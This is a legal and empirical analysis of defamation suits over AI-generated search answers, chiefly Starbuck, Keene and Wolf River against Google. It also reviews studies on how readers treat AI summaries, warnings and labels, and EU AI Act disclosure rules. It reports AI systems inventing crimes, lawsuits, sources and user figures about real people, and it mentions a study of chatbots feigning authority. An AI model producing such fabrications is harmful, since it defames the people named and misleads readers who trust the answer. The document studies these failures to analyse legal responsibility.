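A federal court in Illinois took a similar approach in a third suit, brought by James Keene. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatized his assignment to draw a confession out of a suspected serial killer in prison. He alleges that in May 2025 AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google's AI may have confused the two men. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Google argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing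 that AI Overviews conveyed facts. In September the judge let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he treated the appearance of a disclaimer as a disputed fact.

Warnings help a company less on the question of actual malice than on the question of how readers understood the text, because actual malice concerns what people at the company knew. If an employee knows that a particular accusation is false, a notice beside it does not change that knowledge. Adams observed that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim that the falsehood was intentional.

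### Whose knowledge counts

The parties agreed for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. When the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff must prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, these are usually the reporter and the editors. No employee reads an AI answer before it appears, so it is unclear which people at Google would count as responsible for it.

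Google argued that its legal department was not responsible for the outputs, and that Starbuck had not said what his letters contained. Neither side had given the court the letters. Judge Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same false claims Starbuck was suing over. They might also have reached people who police the AI's outputs and who could have corrected the problem but did nothing. She noted how little case law there is on this question and was not persuaded by Google's argument about its legal department, since managing such a system is a team effort. Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no binding authority that required him to do so at this stage.

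The letters will be harder to use at trial because both came before all 22 outputs, so they can only have reported earlier versions of the same claims. The claim about the Capitol riot appears four times between August 15 and August 27. If the letters mentioned it, Starbuck has a good argument that Google knew it was false. The claim about the shooting appears once, on October 17, and Google may not have known about it before then.

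For a new fabrication like that one, the most Starbuck could show is that Google knew its AI kept accusing him of things he had not done. This is more specific than the general awareness of errors that Walters relied on, because it concerns one particular person. A jury could reasonably find a company reckless if it knows this and lets its AI keep answering questions about him. But no appellate court has yet held that notice of one false statement counts as notice of a later, different one.

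Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weaker. His posts on X were about Bard's answers, which he is not suing over. Adams kept the posts in the case because Google had combined Bard with Gemini, and the two might share a design. She also relied on the rule that inventing a source can be evidence of actual malice. That rule makes sense for a reporter, who knows that the source does not exist. When a model invents a source, it's possible that nobody at the company knows, and Adams does not discuss this difference in her opinion.

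Google's remaining argument concerned damages, which Tennessee law, unlike Delaware's, does not presume. The judge did not have to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as damage. Starbuck had described his fear of an attack on himself or his family, and had received death threats.

### What the Delaware court left open

Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output "can be defamatory". In a footnote, Adams accepted that assumption but took no position on whether Starbuck's claim is viable, given the "murky waters" of defamation law in this area. Claims Journal (2026) reported that she "punted" on the novel issues.

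Google did not seek dismissal under Section 230 or argue that the outputs were somebody else's statements. Its argument about publication concerned only the readers. The ruling is therefore not authority for the view that a company is the speaker of its AI's outputs, or that it adopts them by displaying them. It shows that a plaintiff who alleges specific outputs and earlier complaints can reach discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents.

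### The chatbot's answers about Google

Starbuck relies on two answers that Google's AI gave about Google. One gives the figure of 2,843,917 users. The other describes the AI as having a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically.

Google objected that Starbuck could not accuse the AI of constantly making false statements and then ask the court to believe it on these points. It also suggested that he had used manipulative prompts to get the answer about bias. Adams let both of the AI's answers stand as allegations, because rejecting them would have meant drawing inferences against the plaintiff. She wrote that it was possible that the AI tracks its users and can understand its own design. She called the theory of engineered bias "sensational" but would not disregard it before discovery.

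The judge relied on the user figure, calling it "the necessary link" between the 22 outputs and an audience. This should worry companies, because anyone can ask a chatbot whether it has made false statements about them to other people, and some chatbots will answer yes. The effect may be limited to courts with a standard as low as Delaware's.

The answers would be poor evidence at trial. A language model can't count its users unless somebody has connected it to usage records, so the figure may be fabricated, as the shooting was. A model also ordinarily has no record of why its makers trained it as they did. It may repeat accusations of political bias from the web, or give an answer that fits the premise of a leading question. Google's logs and its engineers' messages would be much better evidence on both points, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

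Starbuck might still want the jury to hear the answers as Google's own admissions. Besides adoptive admissions, Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) covers a party's own statements, statements by a person the party authorized to speak on the subject, and statements by its agents and employees about matters within their jobs. Delaware has a similar rule.

If a Google engineer had emailed Starbuck that his team had deliberately biased the AI, the rule on employees would cover that email, even if he was only repeating what colleagues had told him. The rule is reasonable because employees usually know something about their own work and have little reason to harm their employer with a false confession. Starbuck's lawyers could also question the engineer under oath about how he knew.

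A chatbot offers none of these assurances. It cannot be fired or cross-examined. It may also give the next user the opposite answer, so if every answer counted as Google's admission, Google could have admitted and denied the same bias on the same day.

The wording of Rule 801 is a further obstacle. Authorized speakers and agents both have to be persons, and a chatbot is not a person. That leaves the party's own statements, where Starbuck can fairly argue that if an output about him is Google's statement, an output about Google should be too. The best reply is that a company can be responsible for a statement without having asserted it. The Munich court made this distinction when it held Google responsible for overviews that expressed nobody's conviction. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, and no person at Google asserted that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods.

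The adoptive-admission test does not help Starbuck either, because it requires Google to have accepted the answers as true, and Google is disputing them in court. He would probably have to offer them as machine output and show that the system gives accurate answers about its own users and design. This would be awkward to prove because he also claims that the system invents crimes.

A company's chatbot is more like an employee when the company has set it up to answer questions on a subject and connected it to the relevant records. For example, an airline's chatbot might look up a booking and tell a passenger that her flight was canceled because a crew was missing. The airline chose to give passengers information this way, so it could hardly object if she quoted the answer in court. Starbuck's question about political bias was very different from the passenger's.

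The distinction would be harder to draw for a company that no humans run. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a legal form that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms. If an AI ran such a firm, its answers might be the only account of the firm's decisions.

### Wolf River and the lawsuit that did not exist

Wolf River's sales representatives noticed an unusual number of canceled contracts in late 2024, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the attorney general had never sued the company.

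The complaint, which is part of Wolf River Electric's *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), dates the discovery somewhat earlier, to around September 2, 2024. (LTL LED is the company's legal name.) It reproduces an overview that cited "recent news reports" for a current lawsuit by the attorney general over misleading sales, high-pressure tactics and hidden fees. The overview linked to four pages:

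- a Minnesota Star Tribune article about hidden fees for solar panels;
- a customer review on Angie's List;
- a 2022 announcement in which the attorney general named ten parties to a solar lawsuit, not including Wolf River;
- a KROC News article about the same lawsuit.

According to the complaint, none of these pages reported a suit against Wolf River, and the last two did not mention the company. The complaint does not claim that the Star Tribune article left Wolf River out. If that article discussed Wolf River among other solar firms, it may explain how the AI connected the company with the lawsuit.

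Other searches produced other versions. One overview dated the lawsuit to 2022. Another dated it to March 2024 and counted Wolf River, which does not lend money, among several lenders. A third mentioned settlements that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. Google's search box also suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. The accusation that the attorney general had sued Wolf River recurred, whereas many of the claims about Starbuck appeared only once.

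A note at the bottom of an overview told readers that generative AI was experimental and advised them to consult a professional for legal advice. Wolf River Electric alleges that readers could see the note only after clicking "Show more". The note did not say that the text might be false. If these allegations are accurate, they show why the Delaware judge wanted to know who had seen which notice.

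### The lost contracts and the sums claimed

The complaint describes several customers who left within nine days in March 2025. One canceled a $39,680 contract on March 3 and referred to lawsuits he had found on Google. On March 4 another turned down a $26,400 proposal. On March 5 a customer withdrew from a $150,000 contract, although Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the accusation was false. On March 11 a nonprofit canceled two projects worth about $174,000 in total. Another customer sent a sales representative a screenshot of an overview.

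A customer who produces a screenshot of the output proves both what it said and that somebody read it. Starbuck has no comparable evidence so far. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears to have real economic losses and does not appear to be a public figure. If it is not a public figure, it would ordinarily have to prove only negligence.

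The size of the losses is less clear. The complaint gives prices for five lost contracts and proposals. They total about $390,000, of which Wolf River's profit would have been only a part. All five deals fell through in 2025, so they do not document any of the $24.7 million in damages that the company claimed for 2024 alone in a letter served with the complaint. By June 2025 its estimate was between $110 million and $210 million. Wolf River will need other evidence to show how many customers it lost because of the overviews rather than for ordinary reasons.

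These figures determined which court would hear the case. Wolf River had sued in a Minnesota state court, and Google tried to move the case to federal court. Federal courts can hear a dispute between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake, but the defendant must file for removal within thirty days of learning that the case qualifies. Google received the letter on March 14, 2025, and filed on June 9. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the thirty days had begun with the letter, which made Google's filing late, and sent the case back to state court. That was the latest publicly reported step as of early December 2026, and no reported ruling has addressed whether Google is liable.

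The Minnesota court may have to decide whether Section 230 protects Google, a question Google did not raise in its Delaware motion. Google listed Section 230 and the First Amendment among its defenses in its answer of April 22, 2025. Wolf River had anticipated the Section 230 defense by alleging that Google itself was the "information content provider". If the complaint describes the four pages correctly, Wolf River has the better argument, because no third party supplied the accusation.

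On February 27, 2025, a Reddit user wrote that the attorney general was suing Wolf River Electric, which attributes the post to Google's AI overviews. A later overview could cite that post as its source, and Google might then argue that it was only repeating someone else's claim, even if its own AI had started it.

### Notice as proof of fault

Wolf River's original complaint does not allege that the company told Google about the mistake before suing. Google received the complaint three days after the last cancellation for which it gives a date. Wolf River therefore cannot use notice to prove that Google was at fault for those losses, and will have to show that Google was careless from the start. It could offer expert evidence that automatically comparing each overview with its cited pages, the kind of check the Munich court had in mind, would have caught the error.

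Wolf River is in a stronger position on later overviews. Its complaint gave Google the false text, the searches that produced it and copies of the results pages. These details are far more precise than anything known about Starbuck's letters. Four of Wolf River's officers joined the suit in an amended complaint, which alleged that the publications were still online.

Keene's case, if he can prove it, is the clearest example of a falsehood repeated after notice. He alleges that he complained to Google in May 2025 about the claim that he was serving a life sentence, and that an overview repeated it on June 15, 2026. The court treats him as a limited public figure, so he must show actual malice. His newer complaint, about an overview that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin," has the same problem as the shooting claim in *Starbuck*, because Google may not have known about that particular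 claim.

None of this helps a plaintiff if Section 230 applies. AOL knew about the false advertisements in *Zeran* and was still immune. In American courts, a plaintiff must first establish that the output is not merely information from somebody else before using notice to prove fault.

### Notice as a sign of adoption

Notice may also bear on that earlier question. In *Hellar v. Bianco*, a jury could find that the tavern owners had republished words someone else wrote on the wall by leaving them there. A similar argument is available against a company that did not choose an output. If an employee read the text after a complaint and decided to keep it, that decision would be a human judgment about a particular statement, which AI outputs otherwise lack.

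The argument depends on what the company did. Silence is weak evidence that it accepted a statement as true, since a letter may go unread or reach someone who cannot change the system. In the Aachen case, Google told the doctor it would take no action, which is stronger evidence, particularly if an employee had examined his complaint. A company that tries to remove a falsehood and fails has not accepted it as true, though it may be negligent to keep showing AI answers about that person.

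A court would also have to ask whether Google kept a system running that it knew would repeat a particular accusation. That description fits Wolf River and Keene better than it fits Starbuck, because the accusations against Starbuck kept changing.

A company's response can be evidence both that it was at fault and that it did not adopt the statement. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene alleges that Google apologized to him privately and blamed "an unknown error made by their Artificial Intelligence Platform". If an employee wrote that, it would be an ordinary admission under the rule on employees, unlike the chatbot's answers to Starbuck. The apology would help Keene prove that Google knew the claim was false when an overview repeated it a year later. But it is also evidence that Google did not accept the claim as true. That would not protect Google under the American republication rule. It probably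 would not in Germany either, since users would never have seen a private apology.

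## How readers understand AI answers, labels and warnings

Several of the legal tests depend on how an ordinary reader understands a page, and the German courts relied on their own assumptions about this. Researchers have studied whether people check AI answers and how warnings affect readers, but they have barely studied who readers think is speaking.

### How often readers follow the links

The Munich court thought that users had no reason to check AI Overview. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in only 1%. When a page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in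 15% of visits.

Pew did not see the pages its panelists saw. It repeated their searches in April, by which time some summaries may have changed, and recorded only the first three cited links. The questions that trigger a summary may also be ones people tend to settle without clicking. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed the same data, allowing for the length and form of each query and for differences between people. The gap in clicking between pages with and without summaries remained, though they do not claim that the summaries caused it. They also note that a phone may show no sources until the user presses "Show more".

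PPC Land reported that Google rejected Pew's study, citing a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Whole Whale's *Google's Gaslighting* cites contrary data from the marketing firm Semrush, which compared the same keywords before and after AI Overviews appeared and found that the share of searches without a click fell slightly, from 38.1% to 36.2%. But other changes over that period may also have affected the result.

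Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoid that problem with a randomized experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up, and over 95% of this group noticed no change or were unsure. According to the revised June figures reported by PPC Land, people made 0.62 clicks to outside websites per search when the extension hid an overview and 0.37 when they saw one. Hiding the overviews did not change how satisfied people were with their searches. The sample consisted of desktop Chrome users from a paid survey platform, so the study provides little evidence about searches on phones.

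In a later article, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the overviews produced about 8% of all clicks. That figure is compatible with Pew's 1%, which is a share of visits.

When people saw the overviews, 73% of these searches ended without a click to an outside website, but 54% did so even with the overviews hidden. The experiments therefore support the Munich court's picture of a reader who stops at the summary. They do not show that this reader believes the summary or thinks Google is vouching for it, since some people who do not click may doubt the answer or not care enough to check.

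### How often the answers are wrong or unsupported

Readers depend on an AI summary being accurate if they stop there, and on the cited pages supporting it if they open the links. Researchers have recently measured both. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes tests by the AI startup Oumi. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) splits overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compares each with the cited pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) uses health questions for which doctors had listed what a good answer should and should not say.

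| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,326 factual questions from a standard test | 55,393 trending searches, about half on sports | 3,611 health questions |
| Date | October 2025 and February 2026 | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claims that the cited pages support | 67% | 89% | about 57% |
| Errors | 15% of answers wrong in October, 9% in February | Not measured | 22% of overviews made a false or harmful claim, where doctors had named one to avoid |

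The figures on support differ partly because the studies used different questions and methods. A search about a basketball game is easier to answer from one page than a question about a child's symptoms. Oumi compared each overview only with the passages Google had linked to, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full pages. The software that Agnoli and colleagues used was stricter than their human coders, and their corrected estimate was 57%, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%.

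Google objected that Oumi's test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches. Oumi, which sells AI development tools, replied that Google's models score about the same on a version of the test that Google had corrected. This reply answers the objection about errors but not the one about real searches.

A claim can be true even if the cited source does not support it. In Oumi's February test, 56% of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview matched its sources and how accurate it was. In one of their examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake. None of the cited pages advised this, so opening the links would not have told parents whether the advice was right.

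Claims that appear in none of the linked pages, like the accusation in the Munich case, are fairly common. Xu and colleagues found that 7.0% of the claims did not appear in the cited pages and another 2.7% contradicted them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the system may sometimes write an answer first and then look for matching sources, though they could not test this. If it does, the Berlin court's description of an overview as condensed search results is often inaccurate.

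The Munich court suggested that Google could compare overviews with their sources automatically, and the researchers in these studies did so. The program used by Xu and colleagues matched human reviewers on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The program used by Agnoli and colleagues matched human reviewers on 81 of 100, and most of its mistakes were to reject statements that the reviewers thought the source page supported. A company that relied on the second program would delete many sentences that its sources support.

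Such a check would also miss an accurate summary of a false source. Thomas Germain, co-host of a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's answer listed him first and cited his victory. The Miami Herald quotes him saying that Google repeated his website "as though it was God's own truth".

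False attribution is a separate problem because it gives an invented claim the credibility of a real source. In EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. The EBU and BBC report found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%, rising to 72% for Google's Gemini. The broadcasters have their own interest in how assistants treat news, and they did not test AI Overviews.

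### What warnings and labels do

The fine print under an AI Overview now reads "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses", according to the Miami Herald. Experiments can test whether a warning like this changes what people believe.

In the 2024 study *I'm Not Sure, But...* by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

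*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a fixed disclaimer with other kinds of warning. In the study, 400 online workers answered two hard reasoning questions from law school admission tests and estimated the contents of two jars from photographs. Each person answered alone, then saw advice from an AI model and answered again. The advice was right about half the time. Some people saw it with no warning, some with a fixed disclaimer reminding them to verify it, and some with the model's less certain words highlighted in red.

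On the reasoning questions, people who had first disagreed with wrong advice resisted it 44% of the time without a warning and 56% of the time with the reminder. The reminder did not make them more suspicious of correct advice. Highlighting raised resistance to wrong advice to 62%, but people also seemed to follow correct advice less often. On the jars, none of the warnings clearly helped people tell good advice from bad.

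Even with the reminder, people adopted wrong advice in 44% of these cases. They saw the reminder only four times in about ten minutes, and the researchers expect its effect to fade as users get used to it. The participants could also reason about the questions for themselves, which someone looking up a stranger usually cannot do.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of labeling text as AI-generated. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults the same text either as an AI answer or as traditional search results. People trusted the text less and were less willing to share it when they thought AI had written it. Adding reference links raised trust just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Highlighting the model's level of confidence lowered trust, even where that level was high.

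Other work on sources looks more encouraging. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study of people solving problems with ChatGPT, followed by a controlled experiment. According to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Both findings on sources may be right, because links can help people who open them and reassure people who don't. On a search page, where so few people open the cited links, reassurance is probably the more common effect.

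The placement of a warning has received less attention. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short texts with a disclaimer in small type at the end, in bold type at the end, or in a banner at the top, or with no disclaimer. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 for the bold version, so the question was evidently a poor measure. Some participants took the warning as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. Because the sample was small and highly educated, this effect is a hypothesis for larger studies to test.

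None of these experiments used an accusation against a named person, and most measured trust or reliance rather than whether readers took a sentence as a statement of fact. They can show that a general warning reduces harm a little, but not that it stops readers from taking a claim as fact.

### Whom readers hold responsible

Research on responsibility consists mostly of small studies that touch on the question in passing. *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) reports interviews with 12 people about false information from ChatGPT. Nine said ChatGPT has no consciousness and so does not deceive on purpose. Five held the company that runs it responsible, and four mentioned users. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) tested how chatbots should apologize for errors, and its participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company.

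In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), people judged examples of manipulative chatbot behavior. For a chatbot that feigned authority, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. One participant held both the model and the company responsible but said the disclaimer "puts the company in a grey area". One comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that a warning can affect whom people blame as well as what they believe.

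*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants read about harm involving an AI system. Even those who saw the AI as a leading cause tended to hold its developers causally responsible. Participants judged the human user less harshly when the story included a developer.

These findings suggest that most people do not accept that a machine is responsible for its own statements. But the findings concern blame, which people assign once they know that something has gone wrong, while the adoption test concerns a reader who does not know that the statement is false. Readers can also blame a publisher for a statement without thinking the publisher made it, as when a newspaper prints a false letter that they know someone else wrote. No published experiment appears to vary a company's branding or the placement of an AI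 answer and then ask readers whose claim it is.

### An experiment on who is making the claim

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Participants would search a mock results page for an invented job applicant, and an AI answer would say that she had been convicted of embezzlement. The cited pages would mention her but no conviction. A computer would randomly vary four things:

- whether the answer stands above the ordinary results or below the first few;
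- whether it appears by itself or only after the participant presses a button for an AI answer;
- whether it carries the search company's name or only the words "AI summary";
- whether it has no warning, a general note underneath, or a sentence in the answer saying that the conviction is unconfirmed.

This makes 24 versions, and each participant would see one. The main question should come first and be open: "Who is saying that she was convicted?" Participants would then say how likely they think it is that she was convicted and whether they would interview her. After learning that the claim was false, they would say whom they blame. Assistants who do not know which version a participant saw would sort the replies to the first question into the company, the AI, the linked websites or nobody.

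Two more groups would see the same sentence, one in a newspaper article and the other in an ordinary search extract quoting another website. People say "Google says" about almost anything they find through Google, so the share who name the company means little without this comparison.

If 50% of the readers of one version name the company and 60% of the readers of another do, a study needs about 390 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Position, button and name each divide the whole sample in half, so about 780 people would be enough to test all three. Comparing two of the three warnings uses only two thirds of the sample, which raises the total to nearly 1,200. Testing whether one feature changes the effect of another by the same ten points takes about four times as many people as measuring a single feature, or roughly 3,100, which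 is fewer than Li and Aral recruited.

The button is the hardest part to make realistic. If the researchers tell everyone to press it, nobody has chosen an AI answer. If they let people choose, those who press it may view AI differently from those who don't. Agarwal and Sen had a related difficulty when they sent a third group to Google's AI Mode for every search. So many people in that group dropped out that they treated its results as exploratory. It would be sensible to run the experiment both ways and compare the results.

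The Munich court's view of users would look more realistic than the Berlin court's if most readers named the company even with links beside the text, and less realistic if they named the linked websites. A general note might also make people doubt the conviction without changing whom they name. In that case, the company would have hedged the claim but not disowned it. Judges would still have to decide how careful a reasonable reader should be, which no survey can settle. They should also want a sample from their own country, since Pew, Li and Aral, and Agarwal and Sen all studied Americans.

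## Default placement, branding, opt-in and hedging compared

Nobody has run such an experiment yet, so the best evidence on what makes an output a company's own statement comes from the cases. The first table compares the seven main ones on four possible signs of adoption. The entries for Starbuck and Wolf River are mostly allegations.

| Case | Default placement | Branding | Opt-in | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
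| Munich | Yes, above the search results | Google's search page | No | An "AI" heading, but no warning that the court took into account |
| Berlin | Yes for AI Overview, no for AI Mode | Google's search page | No for AI Overview, yes for AI Mode | Links to sources, but no warning described |
| Aesthetify | No | The clinic's own website | Yes, visitors had to use the chatbot | None reported |
| Air Canada | No | The airline's own website | Yes, visitors had to use the chatbot | None reported, but a link to the correct policy |
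| Walters | No | OpenAI's own product | Yes, the user signed up and typed a prompt | General notices, and a message that ChatGPT could not read the document |
| Starbuck | Not examined | Google's AI products | Not examined | Google relies on notices, but the judge had no evidence of them |
| Wolf River | Yes, above the search results | Google's search page | No | A note that appeared after clicking "Show more" |

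The second table adds control, notice and the source of the claim, which often mattered more to the courts.

| Case | Control over the output | Complaint before the output | Claim in a source | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Yes, according to the court | Yes, similar text reappeared after a complaint | No for the central claim, partly for others | Injunction on most claims | Interim ruling of a regional court |
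| Berlin | No, according to the court | A warning letter, on which the claim did not depend | Yes | Google won | Interim ruling of a regional court |
| Aesthetify | Yes, according to the court | No | No, according to Aesthetify | Injunction | Higher regional court, with permission to appeal |
| Air Canada | Not discussed | No | No, the linked page contradicted it | C$812.02 for the passenger | Decision of a small-claims tribunal |
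| Walters | Not decided | No | No | OpenAI won without a trial | State trial court |
| Starbuck | Not decided | Yes, repeatedly | No | Google's motion to dismiss failed | Discovery can begin |
| Wolf River | Not decided | None alleged | No | No ruling on liability | Back in state court |

None of the four signs consistently matches the results. Google showed an AI Overview by default in both Munich and Berlin, and lost one case and won the other. Users chose to use the chatbots of Aesthetify, Air Canada and OpenAI, but only OpenAI won. Branding doesn't explain the results either, because every output appeared under the company's name or on its own pages. The source of the claim matches the results best. The company won the only decided case in which other websites had made the claim, and lost three of the four in which nobody had. It won the fourth, *Walters*, where the only reader learned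 the truth within ninety minutes.

Five decisions under the laws of three countries cannot prove much, and some plaintiffs sought injunctions while others sought damages. Any ranking therefore has to rest more on how each sign works than on who won.

Of the four, branding is the best evidence of whose statement an output is, followed by default placement, opt-in and hedging. However, hedging has the most effect on whether an output reads as fact, and opt-in has the most effect on how many people read it.

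### Branding

In theory, readers can tell from a company's name on a page who is responsible for the text. Branding does this best when the text is about the company, as it was for Aesthetify and Air Canada. Branding is also relevant to fault in such cases, because the company can easily check the claim.

The Berlin case is the best counterexample. LG Berlin II found that users did not take the text for Google's own, even though Google's name was on the page. A name can show who runs a page without showing who wrote everything on it.

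Branding may do more to make a statement believable, and therefore harmful, when the statement is about someone other than the company. Readers expect an airline to describe itself favorably and may discount what its chatbot tells them, but a search engine has no obvious reason to lie about a solar contractor. Wolf River's customers may have believed the accusation partly because they had found it on Google. Their belief is weaker evidence that Google was the speaker, since a reader can trust Google to find reliable pages without thinking that Google is accusing anyone.

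Branding has a more definite effect under the EU's AI Act, where a company's duties depend partly on whose name is on the system. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company becomes a provider if it modifies another firm's generative system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The definition also covers a company that has a system developed for it. Aesthetify may have been a provider, because it says an outside firm developed and trained the chatbot for its website.

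A dental practice that buys a finished chatbot is more likely to be only a deployer, which the Act defines as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The European Commission explains that "authority" means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, including its outputs. The deployer does not need technical control. These definitions assign duties under the Act and do not determine liability for defamation. But a court could borrow this standard of control for companies like the practice, because the practice has no influence over the algorithms that mattered in Munich.

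### Default placement

Default placement suggests that the company chose to speak. Someone who searches for a name is asking for pages about that person, and the company decides to add an answer. LG München I supports this view, because it treated the overviews as an extra that searching does not need. The Berlin court is again the counterexample, because it treated the overview's position above the results as a sign that the text summarized them.

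Bloomberg Government cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court reaffirmed that the First Amendment protects a platform's decisions about how to arrange and present other people's speech. The article adds that the court considered it irrelevant whether humans or algorithms make these decisions, but this goes too far, because the majority expressly set aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior. *Moody* also concerns how a platform arranges speech, not each item it shows. A newspaper editor who selects readers' letters expresses something through the selection without asserting every claim in the letters.

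The contrary view is that a default setting is not evidence that the company accepts any particular sentence. Google decides once to show overviews for millions of searches, without knowing which of them will mention a crime. This argument holds when someone else wrote the text, because adopting another person's statement usually requires some acceptance of its content. It is weaker when the company's own system wrote the claim, because the company is not passing on anyone else's statement, and the default shows that it decided to publish whatever its system wrote.

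Default placement has clearer effects on fault and audience. A company that shows an answer to everybody can foresee more harm from a mistake, so reasonable care requires more checking. Default placement has less effect on whether a sentence reads as fact, although a reader who did not ask for an AI answer may not notice that they are reading one.

### Opt-in

A company can argue that an opt-in moves some responsibility to the user, who has asked for an AI answer and presumably knows its limits. *Walters* best supports this argument, because Riehl kept prompting ChatGPT after several warnings.

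Visitors also had to start the conversations with Aesthetify's and Air Canada's chatbots, but that didn't help either company. Someone who phones a company's helpline has also chosen to ask, and the answer still counts as the company's. Vetrugno mentions another German example, a September 2025 ruling in which a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication.

The argument is stronger when the user does more than open a feature. A person who tells a chatbot to write an article accusing a neighbor of theft has supplied the accusation, and the chatbot serves mainly as a writing tool. The Hamm court's reservation about slanted questions allows for this distinction. But a person who presses a button marked "Show AI summary" supplies no content. An opt-in should therefore shift responsibility only to the extent that the user's words contributed to the false claim.

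An opt-in has a much clearer effect on the number of readers, because most people never press an optional button. It can also count in the company's favor on fault, because trying a feature with volunteers before showing it to everyone is careful, provided the company looks for mistakes in the meantime. A user who pressed the button also reads the answer knowing that AI wrote it, though not that this particular answer is wrong.

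### Hedging

Hedging worked best in *Walters*, where the most useful warning was about the specific task Riehl had set. The Munich court, by contrast, did not accept readers' ability to check the text as an excuse for Google.

A hedge weakens a claim without attributing it to someone else. "The staff may steal" is weaker than "The staff steal", but both sentences come from whoever wrote the page. "One guest wrote that a cleaner took her earrings" attributes the claim to a guest, and a reader can look for her review. If the guest really wrote it, this attribution matters far more than a general warning in deciding whose statement it is.

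The best argument that hedging affects whose statement it is comes from evidence law, where a printed doubt about a statement counts against treating it as an adoptive admission. That argument does not apply to the republication rule.

A warning can help either side on the question of fault, because it may prevent some harm but also proves that the company knew its system made mistakes. In a Bloomberg Government article, two lawyers at White & Case advise companies that disclaimers alone are not enough. They recommend human review of outputs on sensitive subjects such as crime, because it can show that a company was diligent.

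### Labels that the law requires

EU law now requires companies to disclose some uses of AI, and a company might argue that such a label distances it from the text. The rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Three of its duties matter here:

- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
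- Providers must mark generated content in a form that machines can read.
- Deployers must disclose that AI generated or altered a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm alert, explains that providers of generative systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. A violation can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

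An ordinary AI label shows how a text was made, but not who takes responsibility for it. PPC Land (2026) reports that the marking duty concerns a text's artificial origin, not its creator. The European Commission adds that compliance with Article 50 does not indicate that an output is lawful. A required label is also poor evidence of whether the company trusts the text, because the company had to use it either way. A company that must label a text can still be responsible for it.

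Two details in the guidelines do connect disclosure with responsibility. One concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. The European Commission wants providers to design these agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If a hotel's agent discloses this when it emails a guest about a refund, the guest learns that the message comes from the hotel, and the hotel would find it hard to deny that.

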